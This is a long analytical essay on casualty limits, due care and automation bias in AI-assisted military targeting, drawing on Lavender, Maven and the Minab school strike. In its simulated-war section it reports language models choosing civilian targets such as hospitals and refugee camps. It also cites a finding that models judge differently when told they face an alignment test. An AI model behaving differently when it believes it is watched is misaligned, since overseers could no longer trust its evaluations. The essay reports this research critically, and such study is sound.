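The limit of 20 is right for the gunner but far too high for the lookout. An average would be wrong for both. If the class contained equal numbers of each, the average would be 10.5, and an officer using it would approve a strike that killed ten people to stop a lookout but reject one that killed 15 to stop a gunner.

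One remedy is to split the class of targets and give each part its own limit, as armies do for commanders of different ranks. This works only if officers know which part a man belongs to, and they could not learn that from Lavender's rating.

The less likely a man is to be a fighter, the smaller the expected advantage of killing him, and the rating is an estimate of that likelihood. Suppose that nine in ten of the men rated just above the usual cut-off are fighters, and that on a slow day the army lowers the cut-off until only six in ten of those just above it are. The expected advantage of striking one of these added men is a third lower, so M should also fall by about a third, for example from 18 to 12. The intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described changes to both the cut-off and the limit, but none described a link between them.

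### The first fighter and the ten-thousandth

Even if the fighters in a class were identical, the military advantage of killing each one might not stay constant. The advantage could rise at first, because early losses may disrupt a battalion's plans and later ones may break it as a fighting unit. It could then fall, because the survivors may be hiding in small groups and doing little, and the organisation may be recruiting boys to replace the dead. A commander who would have accepted 20 expected civilian deaths for a fighter in the first week might by that point have no good reason to accept more than a few.

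Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members. If M began at 20 and fell linearly to zero for the last member killed, it would be about 13 for the ten-thousandth and seven for the twenty-thousandth. An officer with a fixed limit of 20 would still approve strikes expected to kill 15 or 18 civilians, because the limit does not account for how many strikes came before.

Thirty thousand strikes at the limit of 20 deaths each would risk 600,000 civilian deaths, more than a quarter of Gaza's population. The actual campaign came nowhere near this total, since most strikes did not reach the limit and the army never hit every fighter. But hardly anyone who accepted 20 deaths for one junior fighter would accept 600,000 for all of them, so the limit of 20 cannot express how many deaths that person thinks the whole aim justifies.

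Working backwards from a limit on total civilian deaths gives a much lower figure for each strike. Suppose a government decided that destroying an entire force of 30,000 fighters could justify at most 30,000 civilian deaths. Strikes on individual fighters could then kill an average of no more than one civilian each. A few strikes could still have a limit of 20 if most others endangered nobody, but someone would have to keep a running total and tighten the rule as the total grew.

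### Why an army might still want a number

Without a limit, two officers in the same room could reach opposite decisions about the same house, and a family's survival would depend on which officer was on duty. The ICTY committee thought such disagreement was normal in close cases. A limit makes the officers' decisions consistent and lets senior people think the question through before a campaign, when there is less pressure to decide quickly.

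A fixed number can also restrain officers who cannot change it. An officer whose friends died the week before may find any number of deaths acceptable, and a frightened one may see every lookout as a threat to his unit. B. argued for trusting a statistical mechanism over a grieving soldier when choosing targets. That argument applies at least as well to limits on civilian deaths, and the limit of five did restrain B.'s unit.

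The need for speed also favors a fixed number, though less than armies tend to suggest. An officer in combat may have seconds to decide, and a figure he can remember is better than no guidance. An officer planning a strike on men asleep at home has more time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party which chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipping precautions.

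A numerical limit also leaves a record that others can check. States usually keep their proportionality assessments secret, partly so that enemies cannot predict their attacks and partly to avoid claims for compensation. But an investigator who obtains the files can quickly compare an estimate of 12 with a limit of ten, whereas a note that the harm was "not excessive" gives her very little to check. Israel's figure of 20 was also specific enough for the public to argue about.

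People use numbers this way elsewhere without believing they have measured anything. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and Benjamin Franklin put the number at a hundred. Courts can use such numbers to judge how cautious to be, and officers could use a casualty limit the same way.

Better software strengthens only part of this case. Thorne (2020), in *Warriors and War Algorithms*, a paper by a US Air Force officer at the Naval War College, argues that AI could model the effects of weapons more accurately and help analysts foresee harm to civilians that they now miss. If he is right, estimates of civilian deaths will improve, but even an officer with a perfect estimate would still need to know what the target was worth.

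### What officers stop asking

The most direct objection is that officers treat the limit as permission. Several of the Israeli officers described this, and the derivation above shows why it is a mistake even when the limit was set with care. Unless the target is worth as much as the ones T was set for, an estimate under T does not show that the strike is acceptable. Human Rights Watch fears that armies will gradually accept statistical outputs in place of the qualitative judgment the law requires, and that the protection of civilians will decline as they do. A limit could encourage this without AI, but software that shows an estimate next to a limit makes it very easy.

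A limit also gives an officer no reason to plan for fewer deaths than it allows. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), Hurka applies a fuller test to the decision to go to war. War must offer a better balance of benefits over harms than every alternative, such as diplomacy. His earlier article makes the same point about tactics. If the officer in the running example can kill the fighter on the road in the morning, bombing the house causes five deaths for no additional benefit. Under a limit of ten, both plans pass, and so would a plan expected to kill nine. The officer still has a legal duty to choose the less harmful method, but the limit doesn't reflect that duty.

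A fixed limit can also tempt staff to choose the lower estimate. If the limit is ten civilian deaths and two estimates, nine and 13, are both defensible, staff can avoid calling for higher approval by using nine. This can happen often without anyone lying.

Finally, a limit on each strike does not account for cumulative harm. Israel's short-lived cap of 500 a day was an attempt to do so. The Pentagon's yearly report to Congress (Department of War, 2026) adds up the civilian casualties it judges more likely than not to have occurred, but that total comes too late to restrain the strikes that caused them. An army could instead add up the estimated civilian deaths as it approved strikes and stop for a review whenever the sum reached a set figure. That figure would also be a fixed number, but it could be weighed against the value of the campaign as a whole.

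### Children

The Protocol refers to "civilian life" without distinguishing ages, and most legal experts take this to mean that every civilian counts the same, but soldiers often treat them differently. In interviews with ten current and former members of the Canadian, Indian, Israeli, Dutch and Sri Lankan armed forces, everyone cared whether children were among the expected victims. An Israeli military lawyer said that the basic rule for targeted killings used to be "you cannot kill children", though practice loosened after October 2023. By contrast, a helicopter crew that had shot two children in Baghdad in 2007 blamed the adults for "bringing their kids into a battle".

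Some lawyers argue that the law should follow the more careful practice and give children's deaths greater weight. Other treaty rules already give children special protection. Harm to property doesn't all weigh the same either. The Yugoslavia tribunal considered the symbolic value of the Old Bridge in Mostar when it judged the attack on it. Opponents worry that once some lives weigh more, others will come to weigh less. But as long as the limit stays the same, the extra weight only adds to the strikes that commanders must reconsider, and removes no protection from adults. If commanders raised the limit to make room for the heavier weights, a strike could kill more adults before reaching it.

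Reisner asked whether one dead child equals "one dead grownup" or five. In the officer's case, counting the two women and three children equally gives five, well under a limit of ten. If each child counts as five adults, the total is 2 + 3 × 5 = 17, and the officer must ask a senior commander. A house with five adult relatives would total five under either method. Counting everyone equally gives both houses the same total, so an officer who would have hesitated over the first may never learn that there are children in it.

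The usual estimates cannot distinguish children from adults, because neither the American tables nor the Israeli phone model includes ages. An army would have to rely on observers, whose reports can change under pressure. On 21 February 2010, American screeners watching video of three pickup trucks in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, reported at least one child. The drone's crew objected angrily, the commander asked whether the screeners meant toddlers or teenagers, and the screeners changed the report to "adolescents". They disagreed about what the word meant. One said nine to 14 years old, and another said seven to 13 and potentially dangerous. The crew passed the order to attack to two helicopters without mentioning children. The strike killed between 16 and 23 people, all civilians, and the injured included children aged five, 12 and 14.

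A numerical weight for children would therefore rest on uncertain sightings and be as arbitrary as the limit itself. Reporting the expected number of children separately would be simpler. The officer would then see "five, including three children" and have to decide what that meant.

### What a number can do within the legal test

A limit is safest when commanders set it for the least valuable target in the class. If killing the lookout could justify one expected civilian death, a limit of one for all junior fighters would never allow a strike that a commander would judge excessive, provided that the estimate was sound and no one in the class was a less valuable target. Strikes on the gunner would go to a senior officer, who could take the gunner's missiles into account. This would take time, and the army would lose some targets while it waited. The reported American practice of a zero limit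 for low-level targets came close to this design. To keep the limit safe, commanders would also have to lower it as the value of the remaining targets fell.

A number used this way sorts strikes for review but does not settle whether any of them is lawful. An attack under the limit is unlawful if the civilian deaths are excessive for that target, or if the officer had a feasible way to avoid them. An attack above the limit may be lawful if the military advantage is great enough. The officer who approves the strike still has to know what the targeted man does, what his death would change that day, and whether waiting until morning would spare his children.

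## How experts, operators and language models judge in tests

Two officers who know everything relevant about a strike may still disagree about whether the expected deaths are excessive. Anyone who claims that software makes such judgments worse assumes that people judge reasonably well without it. Researchers have tested that assumption by asking experts and officers about hypothetical strikes. They have also given people unreliable advice about targets and let language models choose targets in simulated wars.

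### Experts agree on what matters but not on the number

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. The participants read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

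To assess reliability, the researchers checked whether experts gave similar answers to one another, changed their answers when relevant facts changed, and resisted bias. Unlike the ordinary citizens, the academics and the officers responded well to the relevant facts, and they understood the rule in the abstract. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on how to apply it.

Experts can take the relevant facts into account and still disagree about which strikes to allow. Suppose one officer would accept four civilian deaths for a minor target and 12 for an important one, while another would accept 20 and 60. Both triple the number for the more important target, so both understand how the rule works. But if a strike is likely to kill 15 civilians, the first officer would refuse it and the second would approve it, for either target.

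Some of the disagreement followed nationality, with Israeli officers tolerating fewer civilian deaths than American officers. Americans and non-Americans also differed greatly in how much they agreed within their own group, among both academics and officers. The officers answered years before Israel loosened its rules in October 2023. A questionnaire can measure how many civilian deaths an officer would accept if the choice were his, but an officer who treats a limit as permission doesn't make that choice.

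De Wijze and his colleagues concluded that the proportionality rule may not protect civilians reliably even when armies try to obey it. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a co-author, said they had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, "but they couldn't". A later article about the study, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether the experts can give practical guidance. It proposes understanding the rule through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good commander rather than a permitted number of deaths. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the Israel Democracy Institute, would instead focus on what an army does before it decides to attack and how it investigates civilian harm afterwards.

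Tests that use written scenarios may show more disagreement than there would be among officers in a headquarters. People taking the test have to guess at anything a short text leaves out, and they cannot question an intelligence analyst or a legal adviser. Officers in the same unit also learn one another's standards, which would make their answers more alike, though not necessarily better.

In a separate experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), 331 lawyers and legal academics judged whether targeted killings were proportionate. Their answers also changed with the relevant facts.

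### Unidentified victims and overconfidence

People also respond to facts that should make no difference. *What I don't know can hurt you* describes a 2016 experiment in which 464 American adults considered a pilot in Iraq who could fire a missile at a farmhouse. An Islamic State fighter known for making chemical weapons was inside with one other person. Some participants read that this other person was innocent, others that he was a fighter or had some tie to the enemy, and others learned nothing about him. Across the paper's experiments, participants found bystanders' deaths more acceptable when nobody had identified the victims.

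This bias is contrary to the law, which requires an attacker in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian. A casualty estimate may encourage the bias, because "7.7 expected deaths" doesn't describe anyone in particular. An officer who had watched the family at risk on video might hesitate more over the same number. However, the researchers did not test whether estimates have this effect, and their volunteers were civilians recruited online.

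Soldiers can judge the same case quite differently from civilians. In *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations*, participants imagined commanding a camp when people fleeing shelling asked to come in. About 80 per cent of the military participants refused them entry, while the civilians split about evenly. The soldiers tended to justify refusal by citing its long-term effect on the deployment, not just the rules.

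Officials are also too sure of their own estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence, drew on more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by nearly 2,000 military and civilian national security officials. If an officer is too confident that a fighter is at home, he will overstate the military advantage expected from a strike, whether or not he uses software.

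### Identifying aircraft with good and bad advice

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence for trusting it. Both mistakes can cause deaths. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's crew rejected its combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

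Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, among them the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each of them went through ten timed ones:

1. The participant saw a partly hidden aircraft and had ten seconds, or seven in the harder rounds, to identify it.
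2. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.
3. The participant could keep the first answer or change it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with very little background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after the algorithm advised them. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

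These percentages are not error rates, because the advice was often right and someone who changed an answer might have been correcting a mistake. Following the advice may also have been sensible, since the participants could barely do the task. In the practice rounds, with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 answers out of five right, and guessing would have produced 2.5.

### The same test at West Point

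Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

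| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which the person switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The estimated chances are about twice the percentages in the row above because they cover only rounds in which the advice was wrong. They also adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Cadets also paid attention to how well the researchers said the adviser had been tested, which made almost no difference to the public.

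The researchers report that the public and the cadets rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to count people who were right the first time and kept their answer as having rejected the advice. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and about four-ninths of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,560 easier rounds with advice. The comparison includes 1,592, so it seems to cover nearly every such round, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant.

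The cadets may have done better because of their training, but Kahn and her colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were about 23 on average, and the results may not hold for older officers or sergeants.

The test also lets every participant reject the system's suggestions. Kahn and her colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust a system more than it deserves, the fault lies with senior officers, not with the judgment of the person at the screen. The 20-second check that an Israeli officer described would be an example of such a procedure. Kahn and her colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that commanders chose what level of confidence to accept. On either account, a test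 in which cadets are free to reject suggestions is weak evidence of how such a unit would behave.

### Advice about whom to kill

People defer much more when they cannot check the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. Each participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

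When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and 61.9 per cent of the time they made the opposite firing decision to the one their first answer implied. Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent before the advice and 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. It would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had been equally likely to give way whether their first answer was right or wrong, so they did not defer blindly. People who kept their first answer had been more confident in it than those who gave way, and people were less willing to change a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one. In a second experiment, with robots on a screen, most people again reversed their answers when the robot disagreed.

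The researchers say they did not design the task to resemble real targeting. It shows how uncertain people respond when a confident partner contradicts them and they can no longer see the evidence. The West Point cadets gave way much less often, perhaps partly because they could compare the aircraft with a guide. This comparison suggests that an officer who sees only a name and a rating is in a weaker position than one who can see the phone records.

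Advice can also change how people value lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then considered a war in which they had to sacrifice soldiers, civilians or some of each. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill six million people in total, sacrificing all the civilians would kill four million, and there were three compromises in between.

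After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answers. Every cadet received advice, so the researchers cannot tell how many would have changed their answers just from being asked again. An invented war with millions of deaths is also very different from a strike on one house. Still, the cadets received no new facts between their answers, only a different recommendation about which deaths mattered most.

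### Expertise and time pressure

Experiments with volunteers may exaggerate automation bias in professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias. The survey's explanation is that people don't review recommendations when they have no reason to.

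An intelligence officer has a serious reason to review a target, but his commander may be demanding more targets. Expertise protects people best when the experts' superiors want them to use it.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on software, as many critics of military AI assume. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites one study in which people relied on automation more when they had less time and another in which they relied on it less, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often, but the researchers had both shortened the time and hidden more of the aircraft, so the increase cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

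### Language models in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets language models choose when they make the decisions themselves. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024), Meta's LLaMA-3.1 (July 2024) and Google's Gemini 2.5 (2025). The three companies have since replaced these with newer models.

In each simulation, six copies of one model played rival countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on sites that both civilians and armed forces use, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each for the South China Sea,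 Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Strikes on dual-use sites per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than the other two models to choose at least one civilian target. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use sites, which can be lawful targets, and the region made little difference overall. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

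A simulation counted as a breach if any of the six countries ever chose a civilian target. Each country took three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices per simulation, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about once in 73 actions. That rate would still be alarming in a system that proposed thousands of strikes, since no lawful plan includes bombing a refugee camp.

Drinkall also measured how much civilian harm the models accepted, using a measure based on the American casualty limit. He gave each type of dual-use or civilian strike a fixed number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks of that kind, such as five for a bridge and 221 for a residential city. The models chose more harmful targets as the conflict went on, and the average for their chosen strikes rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

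This measure captures little of proportionality. It gives a hospital the same number whatever the attack would achieve, and it gives strikes on military targets no number, although bombing an airbase or a weapons factory can kill civilians too. A model could therefore get a good score by bombing a command bunker under a crowded building. Drinkall presents the scores only as a way to compare models. He warns that making half the available actions strikes may have encouraged the models to attack, and that different prompts might give different results.

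No human officers played the same game, so the results cannot show whether the models chose civilian targets more often than people would. They also don't show how a model adapted for military use would behave. Telling a model that it is taking a test can also change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers asked models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in scenarios that varied in the likely numbers of civilian and military victims, the chance of success, domestic support and economic cost. Adding one sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values changed the ratings. A model that recognises an exercise as a safety test may look more or less careful than it would be in a real headquarters.

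### Whether human disagreement favours software

Someone who reads the Statman experiment could reasonably want software to make the judgment. Like a fixed limit, a program would treat the same facts the same way whoever was on duty, and its owners could test it on thousands of invented cases before a war.

This argument is strong if officers disagree because of tiredness, anger or inattention. Such errors point in different directions, so an average of many answers is probably better than most of the individual ones. The argument is weak if officers disagree about how much a civilian's life should count against a military gain. The difference between Israeli and American officers suggests that at least some of the disagreement is of this second kind, because tiredness is unlikely to divide officers by nationality.

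Software trained on such answers would have to resolve the disagreement somehow. Suppose three experts would accept four, ten and 40 civilian deaths for the same target. The mean of their answers is 18 and the median is ten. A program that used the mean as its limit would approve a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, while one that used the median would refuse it. The outcome would depend on which average the programmer chose. The program would then apply the same limit to every such target, but that consistency would not show that the limit was right.

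Nobody can score a proportionality judgment as right or wrong, except in extreme cases that nearly everyone would call excessive, because there is no agreed answer to check it against. Kahn and her colleagues could count mistakes because every aircraft in their test really was friendly or hostile. Whether a man is a fighter and how many people a strike killed are also matters of fact, so software can learn from its errors on those questions, and armies can compare its answers with their officers' answers.

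The experts in the Statman experiment agreed that the acceptable number of civilian deaths should rise with the value of the target, even though they disagreed about where it should start. Software could use that agreement. If an officer was about to accept 12 deaths to kill a lookout, a program could warn him that he had refused to accept eight to kill a missile gunner the day before. The program would need only his earlier decisions, not a correct number, and he could reply that the circumstances had changed.

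Researchers could use the same idea to test whether a casualty limit makes officers judge worse. They would give two groups of officers the same strikes, vary the importance of the target, and show one group an estimate beside a limit. If officers who saw the limit approved strikes on the lookout and the gunner alike, while the others distinguished between them, the limit would have weakened the one part of the judgment that experts reliably get right.

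## Care, verification and strikes on the wrong target

In the questionnaires about proportionality, researchers told participants who the target was. A real officer can be wrong about that and kill, for example, a teacher who was using a fighter's old phone. Double effect fits such a death badly because the doctrine assumes that people know what they are striking. The death was not a side effect, since the officer meant to kill the man in the house, but he thought the man was a fighter and did not foresee that a civilian would die.

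Whether the officer did wrong depends mostly on how he came to be mistaken. Michael Walzer's idea of due care addresses this in moral terms, and the duty to take precautions addresses it in law.

### Due care and its costs

Walzer proposed due care in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) because he thought double effect excused too much, since a soldier can easily avoid wanting civilians to die. He asked soldiers to also aim at reducing the harm they foresee, and to accept risk to themselves in order to do it. One of his examples comes from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards and his comrades were clearing a village where civilians were hiding in some of the cellars. The safest method for the soldiers was to throw a grenade down the steps and look afterwards. They shouted first, and at one cellar a woman answered just as they were about to throw. If German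 soldiers had been there instead, the shout would have given them time to shoot.

Richards could not foresee that this cellar held a woman, but he knew that some of the cellars held civilians. An officer with a list on which one name in ten is wrong is in much the same position. He knows that some names are wrong but not which ones, so due care requires him to check.

In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and general Amos Yadlin rejected this demand. They argued that soldiers are citizens in uniform, and that a state should not risk their lives to spare enemy civilians in territory it does not control. Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care around the other side's civilians as they would around their own. This dispute matters most for soldiers clearing cellars. When an air force plans to bomb a house, checking a name takes staff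 time and may lose the chance to strike, but it puts nobody in the headquarters in danger. Kasher and Yadlin could still reply that losing the chance endangers soldiers, because a fighter who survives may later kill one.

Attackers have a legal duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, but the duty does not specify how much risk soldiers must accept. In *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis for the law website Just Security, Orenstein (2026) writes that what is feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions, but that target data must at least be reasonably current. Attackers must also take "constant care" to spare civilians, even after a strike has been approved.

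### Two strikes aimed at Shaldan al-Najjar

The two Israeli strikes aimed at the Islamic Jihad commander Shaldan al-Najjar differed mainly in their precautions. The air force gave warnings in 2014, when nobody died, but none in 2023, when the bomb reportedly killed him and 20 relatives.

The warning in 2014 also let al-Najjar escape. Warning the people inside a building does little to hinder a strike meant to destroy the building, but it may defeat the purpose of a strike meant to kill one of them. The Protocol allows for this by requiring a warning only when circumstances permit, and lawyers commonly accept that some attacks depend on surprise. The missing warning therefore does not by itself make the 2023 strike unlawful.

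The officers still had to choose the time, place and weapon that would spare the family as far as was feasible. Al-Najjar was visiting his siblings and would presumably have left at some point. A strike on the road might then have killed him alone, though it might also have missed him or hit passers-by. The public account does not show whether officers considered this option. The order of 7 October, with its limit of 20 and its optional warnings, gave them little reason to look for alternatives.

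Due care required the officers to consider some sacrifice, such as a night's delay or a less certain hit, before they accepted the deaths of al-Najjar's family, though it did not require the army to let him go a second time.

### One name in ten

When intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names, they judged that 90 per cent had some affiliation with Hamas. If the same accuracy held for all 37,000 people on the list, the number marked wrongly was:

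37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

The size of the sample adds some uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 names at random, the true error rate could reasonably lie between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The staff's standard for a correct identification matters more. Hamas governed Gaza, so a man with "some affiliation" might have been a clerk. The total also looks too high. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, but Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, which could account for the difference, but only if the software had found almost every member of both groups. It seems more likely that the staff counted some people who were not fighters, or that the rest of the list was less accurate than the sample.

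The accuracy would also fall whenever the army lowered the rating cut-off. If the ratings mean anything, people with lower ratings are less likely to be fighters, so each reduction adds names that are wrong more often than the names already there. These invented figures show the effect:

| Rating cut-off | People marked | Marked wrongly | Error rate, whole list | Error rate, people just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
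| 90 | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 3% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 1,100 | 5.5% | 8% |
| 70 | 30,000 | 3,100 | About 10% | 20% |
| 60 | 40,000 | 7,100 | About 18% | 40% |

The error rate for the whole list rises fairly slowly because most of the names at the top are still correct. But when B.'s unit lowered the cut-off to find more targets, most of the men it attacked would have been those just added. In the bottom row, four in ten of these added men would be civilians, and a sample taken at the higher cut-off would not reveal this.

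Better checks would have taken a lot of staff time, but not an unreasonable amount. At an hour a name, checking would have taken ten hours for each error caught if staff had caught all 3,700, and 20 hours if they had caught only half. Each error caught would have spared a man and often his family too. An army that worked this way could not have struck as many homes as quickly, but due care requires an army to accept burdens of that kind.

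### Including doubt in the calculation

A chance that the target is a civilian also affects proportionality. Suppose that:

- C is the number of bystanders the officers expect to kill;
- q is the probability that the target is himself a civilian;
- A is the military advantage of killing him if he is a fighter.

If the bomb is certain to kill him, then:

expected civilian deaths = C + q

expected military advantage = (1 − q) × A

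In the running example, C is five. If q is 0.1, the officer should expect 5.1 civilian deaths for nine-tenths of the advantage. The lost advantage matters much more than the extra tenth of a death, because the five relatives die whether or not the man is a fighter, and if he isn't, the strike brings no military advantage.

The formulas also show how far an officer should lower the number of bystander deaths he accepts. Let M be the most civilian deaths he would accept to kill a man he knew was a fighter, and suppose that he would accept half as many for half the advantage. The strike is then acceptable only if C + q is no more than (1 − q) × M, which means:

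C ≤ M − q × (M + 1)

| Chance that the target is a civilian | Most bystander deaths, if M is 20 | Most bystander deaths, if M is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 |
| 10% | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 11.6 | 2.6 |

An officer who thinks five civilian deaths are barely acceptable to kill a known fighter should therefore refuse to strike the family's house if there is a one-in-ten chance that the man is a civilian.

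None of the Israeli officers described an adjustment like this. They said the limit for a suspected junior fighter was the same whatever his rating, and the estimate, like the American one, covered only the other people in the house. In its general statement that it assesses every target individually, the military doesn't say whether its officers allow for doubt about who the target is.

The law requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, so no military advantage, however great, can make up for a 40 per cent chance of killing the wrong person. The treaty doesn't define how much doubt is too much. The formulas are best reserved for the doubt that remains after an officer has made every feasible check.

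### The school in Minab

An error in the record of a building can lead to many more deaths than an error in the record of one man. On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, which was a lawful target.

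Orenstein reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them aged seven to 12, and that the attack killed at least 165 children, teachers and parents. Other counts range from just over 150 to about 180. Airwars researchers spent months recording the victims' names and ages, and Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that more than 100 of the dead were schoolchildren. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles struck. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an inner prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the next missile hit that room.

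President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible. Munitions experts who examined images of the fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a continuing military investigation had found the United States responsible.

The building had once belonged to the naval base, but satellite images show that it became separate between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 it had its own fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls, and the school had run a website for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target information to the US military, still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command took the coordinates from that record, according to Orenstein. WRTV's *Outdated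 intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports the same, citing two people, one of them an official.

Nobody seriously disputes that the building was a school or that many children died there. The physical evidence and the preliminary inquiry both indicate an American missile. The explanation that officers used an outdated record is also well supported, but it comes from people describing preliminary findings, not from a published report. Investigators reportedly submitted the full investigation in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command said it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In September the Pentagon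 still described the incident as under investigation.

### What officials said about the unreleased review

The fullest explanations of the mistake come from two news investigations based on unnamed sources. In July, CNN reported that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence had been ignored before the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three sources, who said that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the strike.

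In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon review that nobody had published. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised its account:

- An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that had no connection to the main intelligence database.
- On Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut its staff for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the Minab site before the strike.
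- To keep up the pace of the first day, staff relied on Maven to prepare proposed targets in minutes instead of hours.
- Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not flag the Minab record.

The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that also describes the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems. These accounts are more believable because they agree, but they may share sources, and officials who opposed the staff cuts or distrust the software have reasons to emphasize the role of the cuts or the software. The headline of Erfan's summary goes further than its text, in which reliance on AI is one of several causes.

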